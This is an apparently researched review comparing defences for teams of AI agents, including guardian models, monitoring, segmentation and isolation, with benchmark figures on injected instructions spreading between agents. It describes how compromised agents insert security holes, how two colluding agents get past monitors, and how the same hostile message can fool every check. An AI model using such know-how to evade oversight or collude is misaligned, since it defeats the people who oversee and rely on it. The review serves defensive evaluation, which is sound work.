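Yang and colleagues don't state what they counted, but the full system's four figures fit exactly if it blocked 150 of the 176 harmful tasks and 4 of the 176 harmless ones. The 2.3% therefore seems to be a rate per task, however many checks each task involved. Because it is based on only four errors, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%.

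On the same reading, GPT-4o's review cut wrongly blocked tasks from 60 to 4 but let 26 more harmful tasks through. Claude Code's second stage has the same effect on a smaller scale. More surprisingly, testing every statement caused more false positives without catching anything extra. Yang and colleagues think irrelevant facts confuse the later components.

In a second test, on business websites, the guardian had an accuracy of 93.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.4%. ShieldAgent, a rival guardian, had an accuracy of 91.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.4%. The rivals' AgentHarm results are harder to compare because those guardians were protecting a bare language model instead of Magentic-One.

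On AgentHarm, the guardian QuadSentinel nearly doubled token use. The agents alone used 3.9 million tokens and took almost three hours, and QuadSentinel added 3.7 million tokens (95%) and about an hour (33%). Of its rivals, ShieldAgent increased token use by 186% and time by 62%, and GuardAgent increased them by 266% and 124%.

Yang and colleagues designed the guardian to stop hostile messages between agents, but the harm in AgentHarm starts with the user's request. The results therefore give little indication of how well the guardian contains a failure that starts inside the team.

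### Checks that the guardian writes itself

A fixed policy covers only the dangers its writers anticipated. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has the guardian generate its own checks and store the useful ones. When an agent wants to act, AGrail searches its memory for checks it used on similar actions. One language model, the Analyzer, revises them, merges duplicates and adds new ones, guided by general goals such as keeping data confidential and intact. A second copy of the same model, the Executor, deletes checks that are redundant, wrong or too strict, and carries out the rest by reasoning or with a tool. If the result is unsafe, AGrail blocks the action. Either way, it stores the revised list for next time.

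For example, suppose a user asks an agent to move a file into a folder that already contains a file of the same name. The move would overwrite the existing file, even though the command looks harmless. AGrail can generate a check for whether the target file already exists, use a tool to look in the folder, and stop the move.

This adaptability also makes AGrail harder to audit. Because it adds and deletes checks, earlier test results may no longer hold, and a bad deletion could affect later decisions about similar actions. Luo and colleagues built it to guard the actions of a single agent, so Xie and colleagues had to adapt it before using it on messages between agents.

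### Tests on current models

Two evaluations from 2026 use recent models and include failures that involve several agents. *MAS-Guard* uses a guardian running on Gemma 4 26B to protect agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and Muse Glimmer. The guardian checks each agent for injected instructions and for actions that the user's request doesn't support. Across the whole system, ordinary software checks whether each message follows a permitted route and has the right format, and Gemma compares the message's content with a "charter" describing what each agent is for.

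Across six benchmarks, attack success fell from between 27% and 31% to between 4% and 9%, depending on the agents' model. More than half of those attacks targeted single agents, though. One benchmark, ACIArena, tests injected instructions that pass from agent to agent, and there the improvement was smaller. These are the attack success rates with GPT-5.6 Terra:

| Active checks | All six benchmarks | ACIArena |
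|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Fixed rules for routes, formats and tools | 26.4% | 22.3% |
| Model checks at each agent | 7.8% | 23.8% |
| Model checks of content against charters | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| All | 4.8% | 11.0% |

The checks at each agent were by far the most effective overall but did almost nothing against injections that spread. An operator who chose a guardian by its average score could easily pick the wrong one for stopping a cascade. The fixed rules also made little difference, probably because most of the attacks used routes and tools that the agents were allowed to use.

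Kachuee and colleagues tested their own system, and an AI agent wrote the charters after reading each public benchmark's documentation and some sample cases, so the system might do worse in a real deployment. Agents completed harmless tasks about as often with the guardian as without it, but the researchers didn't measure how often agents finished legitimate work during an attack.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares several existing types of defence. In one setting, a team of coding agents shares a code repository and a compromised agent tries to insert security holes. The attack succeeded in 72% of runs without a defence, and in 12% with either a guardian that remembers earlier actions or a simpler check that judges each action separately. (The paper calls the simpler check a monitor, although it blocks actions.) In this experiment the small model GPT-5 Nano oversaw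 agents running on GPT-5.4, so a guardian doesn't have to be as capable as the agents it checks.

Neither defence helped when two agents colluded. The attack succeeded in 30% of runs with no defence, 30% with the simple check and 34% with the guardian. Hagag and colleagues explain that each agent's actions can look harmless separately. Their samples were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but large enough to detect one as big as the benefit against a single compromised agent. All the attacks followed fixed templates, so both defences might do worse against an attacker who adapts.

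### From an error per check to an error per run

False blocks add up over a run just as a monitor's false alarms do. If a guardian wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 50 messages has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finishing without a block. If a single block ends the run, the guardian wrongly stops about 64% of harmless runs. To bring that below 5%, the guardian must wrongly block no more than about one harmless message in 1,000.

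It is therefore essential to know what a published rate counts:

| Guardian | Unit | Harmless units wrongly blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel prototype with Gemma 4 | Message | 11% |
| Claude Code, both stages | Action | 0.4% |
| QuadSentinel with GPT-4o | Apparently a whole task | 2.3% |
| Simple check in *ORBIT* | Task with at least one false block | 28% |

QuadSentinel's 2.3% false positive rate may not be directly comparable with Claude Code's 0.4%, because it seems to cover all the checks in a task, while the 0.4% applies to each check. At 0.4% per check, 50 independent checks would produce at least one false positive in 18% of harmless runs. *Running auto mode in production*, a customer account published by Anthropic, the vendor, reports that one team found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions, but doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

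A run can continue after a false block. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. *ORBIT* reports a similar result. The simple check wrongly blocked something in 28% of harmless tasks, but agents completed about as many tasks as before because they tried again. Making the check less sensitive removed the false blocks but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%, so allowing retries was clearly the better option there.

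Retries also give a compromised agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the guardian. If a guardian misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts gets through 43% of the time. Claude Code limits retries by calling in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### When the same message fools every check

Checking a message several times catches more attacks only if the guardian doesn't make the same error each time. In the purchasing team, a hostile message takes four hops to get from the reader to the mailer. Suppose a guardian checks every hop and misses 20% of hostile messages. If its errors are independent, a hostile message passes all four checks with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If it misses the same messages at every hop, the probability is 20%, the same as with one check.

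A mixture of the two is more realistic, but it is much closer to the bad case than one might expect. Suppose 10% of hostile messages always fool the guardian, and it misses one in nine of the rest at random. A single check then misses 20% again. After four hops, about 10% still get through, and almost all of these are messages that always fool the guardian, so more checks by the same guardian wouldn't stop them.

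Gosmar and Dahl ran their guardian model, Gemma, twice on all 1,000 messages, with settings that minimise randomness, and each message got the same verdict both times. A message that got past the guardian once would therefore probably get past it again at the next hop if it were copied exactly, as self-replicating text is. Agents that retell a claim in their own words give the guardian slightly different text to judge, but the new wording may also sound more harmless.

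### Objections and safeguards

Restricting what a guardian model reads is one answer to an objection many security engineers would raise, that the guardian reads the same hostile text as the agents it protects. Claude Code's guardian sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of files and web pages. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to some address and the agent obeys, the guardian sees only an attempt to send passwords that the user didn't ask for. When Anthropic also gave the guardian the withheld material, it became worse at catching agents that overstepped. QuadSentinel lets its guardian read untrusted text, but only as values in a fixed format, after removing phrases that look like instructions.

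A guardian can't check facts it doesn't see. Claude Code's guardian can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up, and a similar guardian in the purchasing team wouldn't see that the PDF gives a delivery time of six weeks. To catch that error, the operator would need another check that reads the PDF and outputs only whether the two delivery times match.

*MAS-Guard* also compared its guardian with FIDES, a design that keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans the work. FIDES let 1.2% of the ACIArena attacks succeed, compared with 11.0% for the guardian. Its agents completed enough harmless tasks to meet the researchers' standard on ACIArena, but too few over all six benchmarks. For some tasks, it may be safer to keep hostile text away from the agents than to have a guardian look for it.

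A guardian may also share the agents' weaknesses, especially if both run on the same model. Using a different model for the guardian should help, and both *MAS-Guard* and *ORBIT* report large improvements from guardians set up this way. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the difference in models, since models from separate companies learn from much of the same text. Operators can check for shared weaknesses by measuring the attack success rate of the whole system. The guardian's detection rate on a list of messages doesn't show whether it misses the messages that would also fool the agents.

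Like a gateway, the guardian can become a single point of failure. If it crashes, the operator has to choose between letting everything through and stopping all work. Gosmar and Dahl suggest that Sentinels report their own status, so that a crash doesn't go unnoticed. Attackers can also mislead a guardian directly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge for their own system.

Narrow authority limits the damage when a guardian fails. A guardian that can only answer yes or no may pass a bad message or block a good one, but it can't send false claims of its own. One that rewrites every message, like the Inspector that Huang and colleagues tested, could spread an error to the whole team. For the same reason, a guardian shouldn't have tools or passwords it doesn't need for its checks.

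Fixed rules should stay in force even when a guardian is used. They caught few attacks in either the Sentinel or the *MAS-Guard* tests, but a limit on whom the mailer can write to holds whatever any model outputs. Kachuee and colleagues treat sandboxes and access controls as separate protections that their system doesn't replace. Such protections matter most for agents supplied by another company, because the guardian can check only the messages these agents exchange with the rest of the system and can't undo anything they have already done internally.

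## Effect and cost of the four interventions compared

The figures given so far aren't directly comparable. CASPIAN's 79% is the share of attacks detected, while the 0% for AgentWorm's sandbox is the share of attacks that survived a restart. The studies also used different agents, tasks and attacks. A few studies ran several defences on the same tasks, which allows a fairer comparison, but none covers all four interventions.

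### Clean runs and finished work

Xie and colleagues compared three settings of their own layer with three other defences. They used MetaGPT, which they class as a chain, AutoGen (a mesh) and LangGraph (a star). The tasks were data analysis, step-by-step calculation and general knowledge questions. In each run they injected one false claim, either stated on its own or presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. They tested each defence in 1,080 runs.

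Their layer removes single claims from messages, so it is a kind of guardian model. The other defences were:

- self-reflection, where each agent reviews and revises its own message before sending it;
- AGrail, a guardian that they adapted to check each message as a whole;
- a control-flow guard modelled on ControlValve, which restricts which agent may call which and is therefore close to segmentation.

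A clean run is one whose final product is free of the false claim, even if nobody could use it.

| Defence | Clean runs | Safe completion | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Layer, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
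| Layer, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

In separate tests, Xie and colleagues attacked the same frameworks without a defence. About 32% of those runs were clean when averaged in the same way, so self-reflection made no measurable difference. Nearly all of these clean runs involved the bare claim, which agents mostly ignored.

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept over three quarters of runs clean, but most of those runs produced nothing usable. When AGrail flags a message as unsafe, it replaces the whole message with a placeholder. For example, if the records agent in the purchasing team sends the analyst twenty past orders and one sentence repeating the supplier's claim, AGrail removes the orders along with the claim, and the analyst has nothing to analyse. Almost every agent repeats a persuasive claim, so a guardian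 that detects the claim blocks almost every message.

The control-flow guard can't remove a claim from a message, and the work presumably stops when no permitted routes are left to try. An unfinished product contains no false claim, so it still counts as clean.

The results by task fit this explanation. With AGrail, the agents safely completed 21% of the general knowledge questions, which one agent can often answer alone, but only 5% of the calculations, where each step depends on the previous one. The layer avoids much of this loss because it returns a message to its sender for rewriting, so the twenty past orders would still reach the analyst.

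AGrail probably left the teams with fewer usable results than no defence would have, since most of the 32% of undefended runs that were not corrupted were presumably usable. But it cut the share of corrupted products from 68% to 21%. If a corrupted recommendation does at least half as much harm as a good one does good, AGrail was better than no defence in these tests. That holds only because every run contained an attack.

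### What a usable result really costs

The token and time columns average only the runs that ended safely, which makes a defence that rarely finishes safely look more efficient than it is. In one combination of framework and attack, AGrail completed about one run in 120 safely, and its published token average is the 14,300 tokens used in that single run.

If failed runs used as many tokens as safe ones, AGrail used about 181,000 tokens for each usable, clean result and the control-flow guard about 83,000. The layer used 24,000 in its lowest-token setting and 62,000 in its strictest. Failed runs may stop early, so the real gap is probably smaller.

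In another part of the same study, an undefended run used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. The layer's lowest-overhead setting used roughly three times as many tokens and took nearly four times as long. The strictest setting used nearly eight times the tokens and took over five times as long.

Moving from the lowest-token setting to the strictest gives about five more safe completions per 100 runs and uses about 730,000 extra tokens for each of them. The benefit varies a lot with the type of false claim. On LangGraph, when the claim looked like company policy, 58% of runs stayed clean under the lowest-token setting and 85% under the strictest. When it looked like a security fix, 77% stayed clean under all three settings.

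Xie and colleagues compared their own design with other defences that they had adapted themselves, and a version of AGrail designed for messages might block less. Their layer could also check claims against a knowledge base they had built, while the other defences had only the task and its data source. That advantage probably explains little of the cheapest setting's result, because that setting skips this kind of verification.

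The study doesn't include isolation. It covers monitoring only indirectly, through the version of the layer that detected false claims but couldn't block them. That version did no better than no defence.

### What defences do to harmless work

Most runs in a real system contain no attack, so a defence's effect on ordinary work can matter more than its effect on attacks. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its benchmark has 1,356 test cases in which an attacker uses a compromised agent, input or message to hijack a team of agents, disrupt its work or steal confidential data.

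They compared six defences on programming tasks:

- a small classifier trained to flag injected instructions;
- delimiters, which mark off text that comes from elsewhere;
- a "sandwich", which repeats the original task after such text;
- AGrail;
- G-Safeguard, which cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents;
- ACI-Sentinel, the researchers' own defence, which reduces an agent's context after each step to what the task requires.

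The table gives averages over AutoGen, AgentVerse and MetaGPT.

| Defence | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking succeeded | Disruption succeeded | Data theft succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 74% | 79% | 59% |
| Classifier | 44% | 80% | 82% | 53% |
| Delimiters | 46% | 71% | 81% | 55% |
| Sandwich | 61% | 41% | 46% | 63% |
| AGrail | 31% | 29% | 86% | 39% |
| G-Safeguard | 39% | 49% | 88% | 44% |
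| ACI-Sentinel | 53% | 7% | 55% | 6% |

The scores without an attack appear to come from 30 tasks run three times, so the difference between 59% and 53% may be chance. The drop to 31% with AGrail is much too large to be chance. Without an attack, AGrail reduced the share of solved tasks from 58% to 7% on MetaGPT but only from 60% to 54% on AgentVerse, so the loss depends heavily on the team it protects.

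This changes the earlier calculation in AGrail's favour. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack, AGrail loses 27 usable results per 100 harmless runs, and it performs as well in the attacked runs as it did for Xie and colleagues. The harm from a corrupted result would then have to be almost 600 times the benefit of a usable one for AGrail to be worth installing. The figure is rough because it combines two different tests, but it shows how much the frequency of attacks matters.

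AGrail and G-Safeguard also made disruption more successful, because an attacker who wants the work to fail benefits from a defence that stops it. An and colleagues attribute G-Safeguard's poor results to the setting it was designed for, where identical agents vote on an answer. In these programming teams, the agents have different roles, so cutting one off can remove a step that no other agent performs.

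The sandwich did surprisingly well for such a simple method. On MetaGPT, it reduced successful disruption from 80% to 0%. But successful data theft there rose from 60% to 72%, which an operator who tested only disruption would have missed. An and colleagues explain that the theft instructions were part of the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforced them.

ACI-Sentinel performed best overall in a test by its own developers, but disruption on AgentVerse succeeded more often with it (74%) than without a defence (60%). An and colleagues could not test newer models such as GPT-5 because of the cost of model calls.

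A low attack success rate can reflect an incompetent team. CAMEL, another system in the benchmark, had the lowest hijacking rate in programming, at 20%, while two other systems reached 100%. But CAMEL solved only 14% of the programming tasks without an attack, and An and colleagues think the same lack of ability often kept it from carrying out the injected instructions.

### The cost in cooperation

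Some defences try to make each agent less susceptible instead of checking what passes between agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these defences in a simulated chemistry lab run by seven agents. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent an instruction meant to make the lab's robot cause an explosion. They never chose the lab manager or the robot's operator as the first recipient, so the instruction usually had to spread before it could do damage.

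Two of the defences were safety instructions in every agent's system prompt. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a different hostile request safely. Each type had a passive version, where the agent only refuses, and an active version, where it also warns the other agents.

With no defence, an average of 76.7% of runs across five OpenAI models ended without an explosion. The share rose to 83.3% with passive vaccines, 87.2% with passive instructions, 87.8% with active instructions and 90% with active vaccines. Each average covers 180 runs, which is enough to show that active vaccines helped but not to rank all four defences. On GPT-4o mini, the most vulnerable model, passive vaccines left the share at 50% and active vaccines raised it to 86.1%.

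To measure how this protection affected cooperation, Peigné and colleagues sent harmless but unusual instructions to 30 agents that had each exchanged seven messages. They tested six such instructions on six models, with each defence and with none, for a total of 5,400 trials, and counted how often the agent complied. For some models, the safest agents were also less cooperative.

Peigné and colleagues conclude that their defences tend to make agents less able to collaborate, and they warn that a test of security alone could miss this loss.

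Compliance is a narrower measure than safe completion, because an agent can follow an odd request even if its team never finishes its research. A run in the lab could also count as safe because the agents had stopped messaging each other. The study therefore doesn't show how much work a defended team gets done.

A defence can also make agents too similar. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) examines agents that chat in pairs and pass on hostile content. Existing defences steer all agents towards retrieving the same piece of harmless content, a shared "cure". This stops the spread, but the agents don't return to their earlier behaviour and become permanently more alike. Differences between agents may be the main reason to have several of them debate a question.

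### The four interventions side by side

The table brings these results together with the strongest evidence from single-defence tests. The last row lists things that none of these studies measured.

| | Monitoring | Segmentation | Isolation | Guardian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How soon cleanup can begin | Which agents a claim can reach | What a compromised agent can damage or save | How many bad messages and actions get through |
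| Best evidence | CASPIAN caught 79% of attacks while flagging 5% of harmless runs | The control-flow guard kept 76% of runs clean, with 16% safe completion | AgentWorm's sandbox cut the share of trials in which hostile text was saved from 79% to 0% | Xie and colleagues' layer kept 89–94% of runs clean, with 88–93% safe completion |
| Running cost | Under 1% more time for CASPIAN, plus staff time for alarms | No figure for fixed links, which need almost no computing | Under 30% more time for most queries in IsolateGPT | About 3 to 8 times the tokens for the layer, about twice for QuadSentinel |
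| Lost function | None until someone acts on a false alarm | Segmented programming teams completed 38–48% of tasks, a single agent 58% | CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, an undefended assistant 84% | From very little (MAS-Guard) to most of the work (AGrail) |
| Typical failure | Staff don't act on a correct alarm | The claim follows a permitted link, or one missing from the map | A shared service connects the sandboxes | The same message fools the guardian and the agents |
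| No figure for | Safe completion when staff respond to the alarms | Safe completion with separate groups and a gateway | Safe completion in a team of agents | False blocks during long use in a working team |

Guardian models are the only one of the four interventions with good evidence that they can contain a false claim and still let the team of agents finish its work. This is partly because researchers can easily test a guardian by putting it between agents in an existing framework. Testing monitoring properly would require people who respond to alarms, and testing isolation would require realistic files, accounts and networks.

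The segmentation entry is also weaker evidence than it looks. The control-flow guard makes decisions while the agents work, so its losses are a poor guide to those of a team whose operator only removed a few unnecessary links beforehand.

### Where one intervention covers for another

Interventions complement each other best when they fail for different reasons. If the mailer can write only to the manager's address, it can't send the order history to an outsider, even if a guardian misses the supplier's hidden sentence telling it to. Isolation can't correct a wrong delivery time of six days, but a guardian that compares the summary with the PDF can.

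Segmentation limits the damage when an alarm comes late. In the mesh of five, about 97% of agents would be relying on the claim by the time an alarm came in the fifth round. If the operator had split the team into groups of three and two, at most three agents would need cleaning. Staff would also have fewer messages and files to check, though the alarm would come no sooner.

Monitoring can reveal a gap in an agent's isolation. It did so at OpenAI in September, but the automatic stop then failed. An operator who relies on monitoring and isolation together has to test the stop as well as the alarm.

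Some interventions work against each other when combined. Active vaccines, for example, depend on agents warning one another, and segmentation removes some of the links that would carry those warnings.

Monitoring, segmentation and guardian models that cover only the planned links between agents cannot stop a failure from spreading through an unplanned channel, such as the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Stricter network isolation could have closed that channel.

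A plausible, unintentional error, such as a wrong delivery time, is even harder to stop. Monitoring, segmentation and isolation are weak against it, and a guardian model needs access to the right source to catch it. If the guardian and a judge model used for monitoring both run on the same model as the agents, they may all accept the same mistake.

Few studies have measured combinations of these interventions, and adding layers doesn't always help much. MAS-Guard with all its checks did barely better than with its charter checks alone against the ACIArena attacks.

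The losses also accumulate when designs are combined. CaMeL completed about 92% as many tasks as an undefended assistant, and the segmented programming teams completed 66 to 83% as many as a single agent. If these losses were independent, a system combining two such designs would complete 60 to 76% as many tasks as one with neither. The actual figure could be quite different, because the two results come from different kinds of task.

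### Central designs

A central agent, or orchestrator, makes a team of agents easier to monitor because most messages pass through it. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on whether it also makes the team safer. The benchmark contains 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks from areas such as healthcare and finance. The main tests compare ten models and several ways of organising agents, with no added defence.

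In AutoGen, hostile text in a tool result succeeded in 27% of cases with an orchestrator, 56% with a fixed rotation and 52% with a "swarm", where each agent chooses the next. When the hostile instruction was part of the user's request, the rates were about 82%, 79% and 68%.

The likely explanation is that the attacks enter at different points. A tool result first reaches a worker, and the orchestrator then decides what happens next, whereas the user's request goes straight to the orchestrator, which builds its plan on it. In Xie and colleagues' star networks, a claim also spread much further from the hub than from a worker. Kavathekar and colleagues call the orchestrator a single point of failure, although they didn't test attacks that compromise it directly.

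Central designs can be easier to protect, but a failure at the hub can do more harm. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the star had the highest share of wrong answers without a defence, but with G-Safeguard it did about as well as the other layouts. An operator who chooses a star for its convenience but doesn't protect the hub therefore risks more wrong answers than with another layout.

Concentrating checks on influential agents can save a lot of computing. The middle setting of Xie and colleagues' layer fully verifies uncertain claims only when they come from such agents. Overall, it achieved 91% safe completion with 54% of the tokens used by the strictest setting, which achieved 93%.

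Almost all of that saving came from the chain and the mesh. In LangGraph, the star, both settings used about 36,000 to 42,000 tokens. Most messages there probably come from the hub or another agent that counts as influential, so the middle setting checks nearly everything.

The hub also isn't always the most dangerous agent to have compromised. When An and colleagues compromised one agent at a time in CAMEL running on GPT-4o, the greatest risk of hijacking came from the critic, of disruption from the agent that specifies the task, and of data theft from the assistant. Protecting any single agent would have left the riskiest agent exposed for at least two of these attacks.

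### Official guidance

All of these experiments assume that one operator controls every agent. Official guidance has begun to deal with cases where that isn't true. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, prepared a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that follows up their 2025 work on systems with a single owner. The report doesn't commit the government to any policy. It divides deployments into three tiers:

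- singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent;
- federated governance, where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules;
- open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

The authors mainly argue that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the tier. The experiments support this indirectly, because the best results require access that an operator has only in the first tier. Xie and colleagues' layer has to intercept every message, and CASPIAN needs records from every agent.

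Suppose the supplier runs its own agent, which answers the purchasing team's questions. The company can isolate its own reader and put a guardian on the connection, but it can't clean the supplier's agent or inspect its memory. If a false delivery time starts with the supplier's agent, CASPIAN could at best trace it to the company's reader. Reid and colleagues warn in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that an organisation may be unable to see how another company's failure reaches it.

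They also describe hostile instructions that change as they spread, like a computer virus that rewrites itself to avoid detection. The evidence on how dangerous this is is mixed. Retelling weakened the hostile instructions in *AgentWorm*, but it also gives a changing message more chances to get past a guardian model.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has started a project to score vulnerabilities in AI agents. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025), written in parallel with that project, defines "agent cascading injection", the type of attack that ACIArena later tested. It relates the attack to the "blast radius", or how far a compromise can reach, and proposes stress tests for the protocols agents use to communicate. Engineers could use measurements from these tests to compare designs.

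Reach is worth measuring because the same claim spread to 10% or 100% of a LangGraph team depending on where it started. But AGrail would get a high score based on reach alone, because it kept 79% of runs clean. To be useful for choosing a defence, the score would also have to include safe completion during attacks and the share of harmless tasks the team still finishes.
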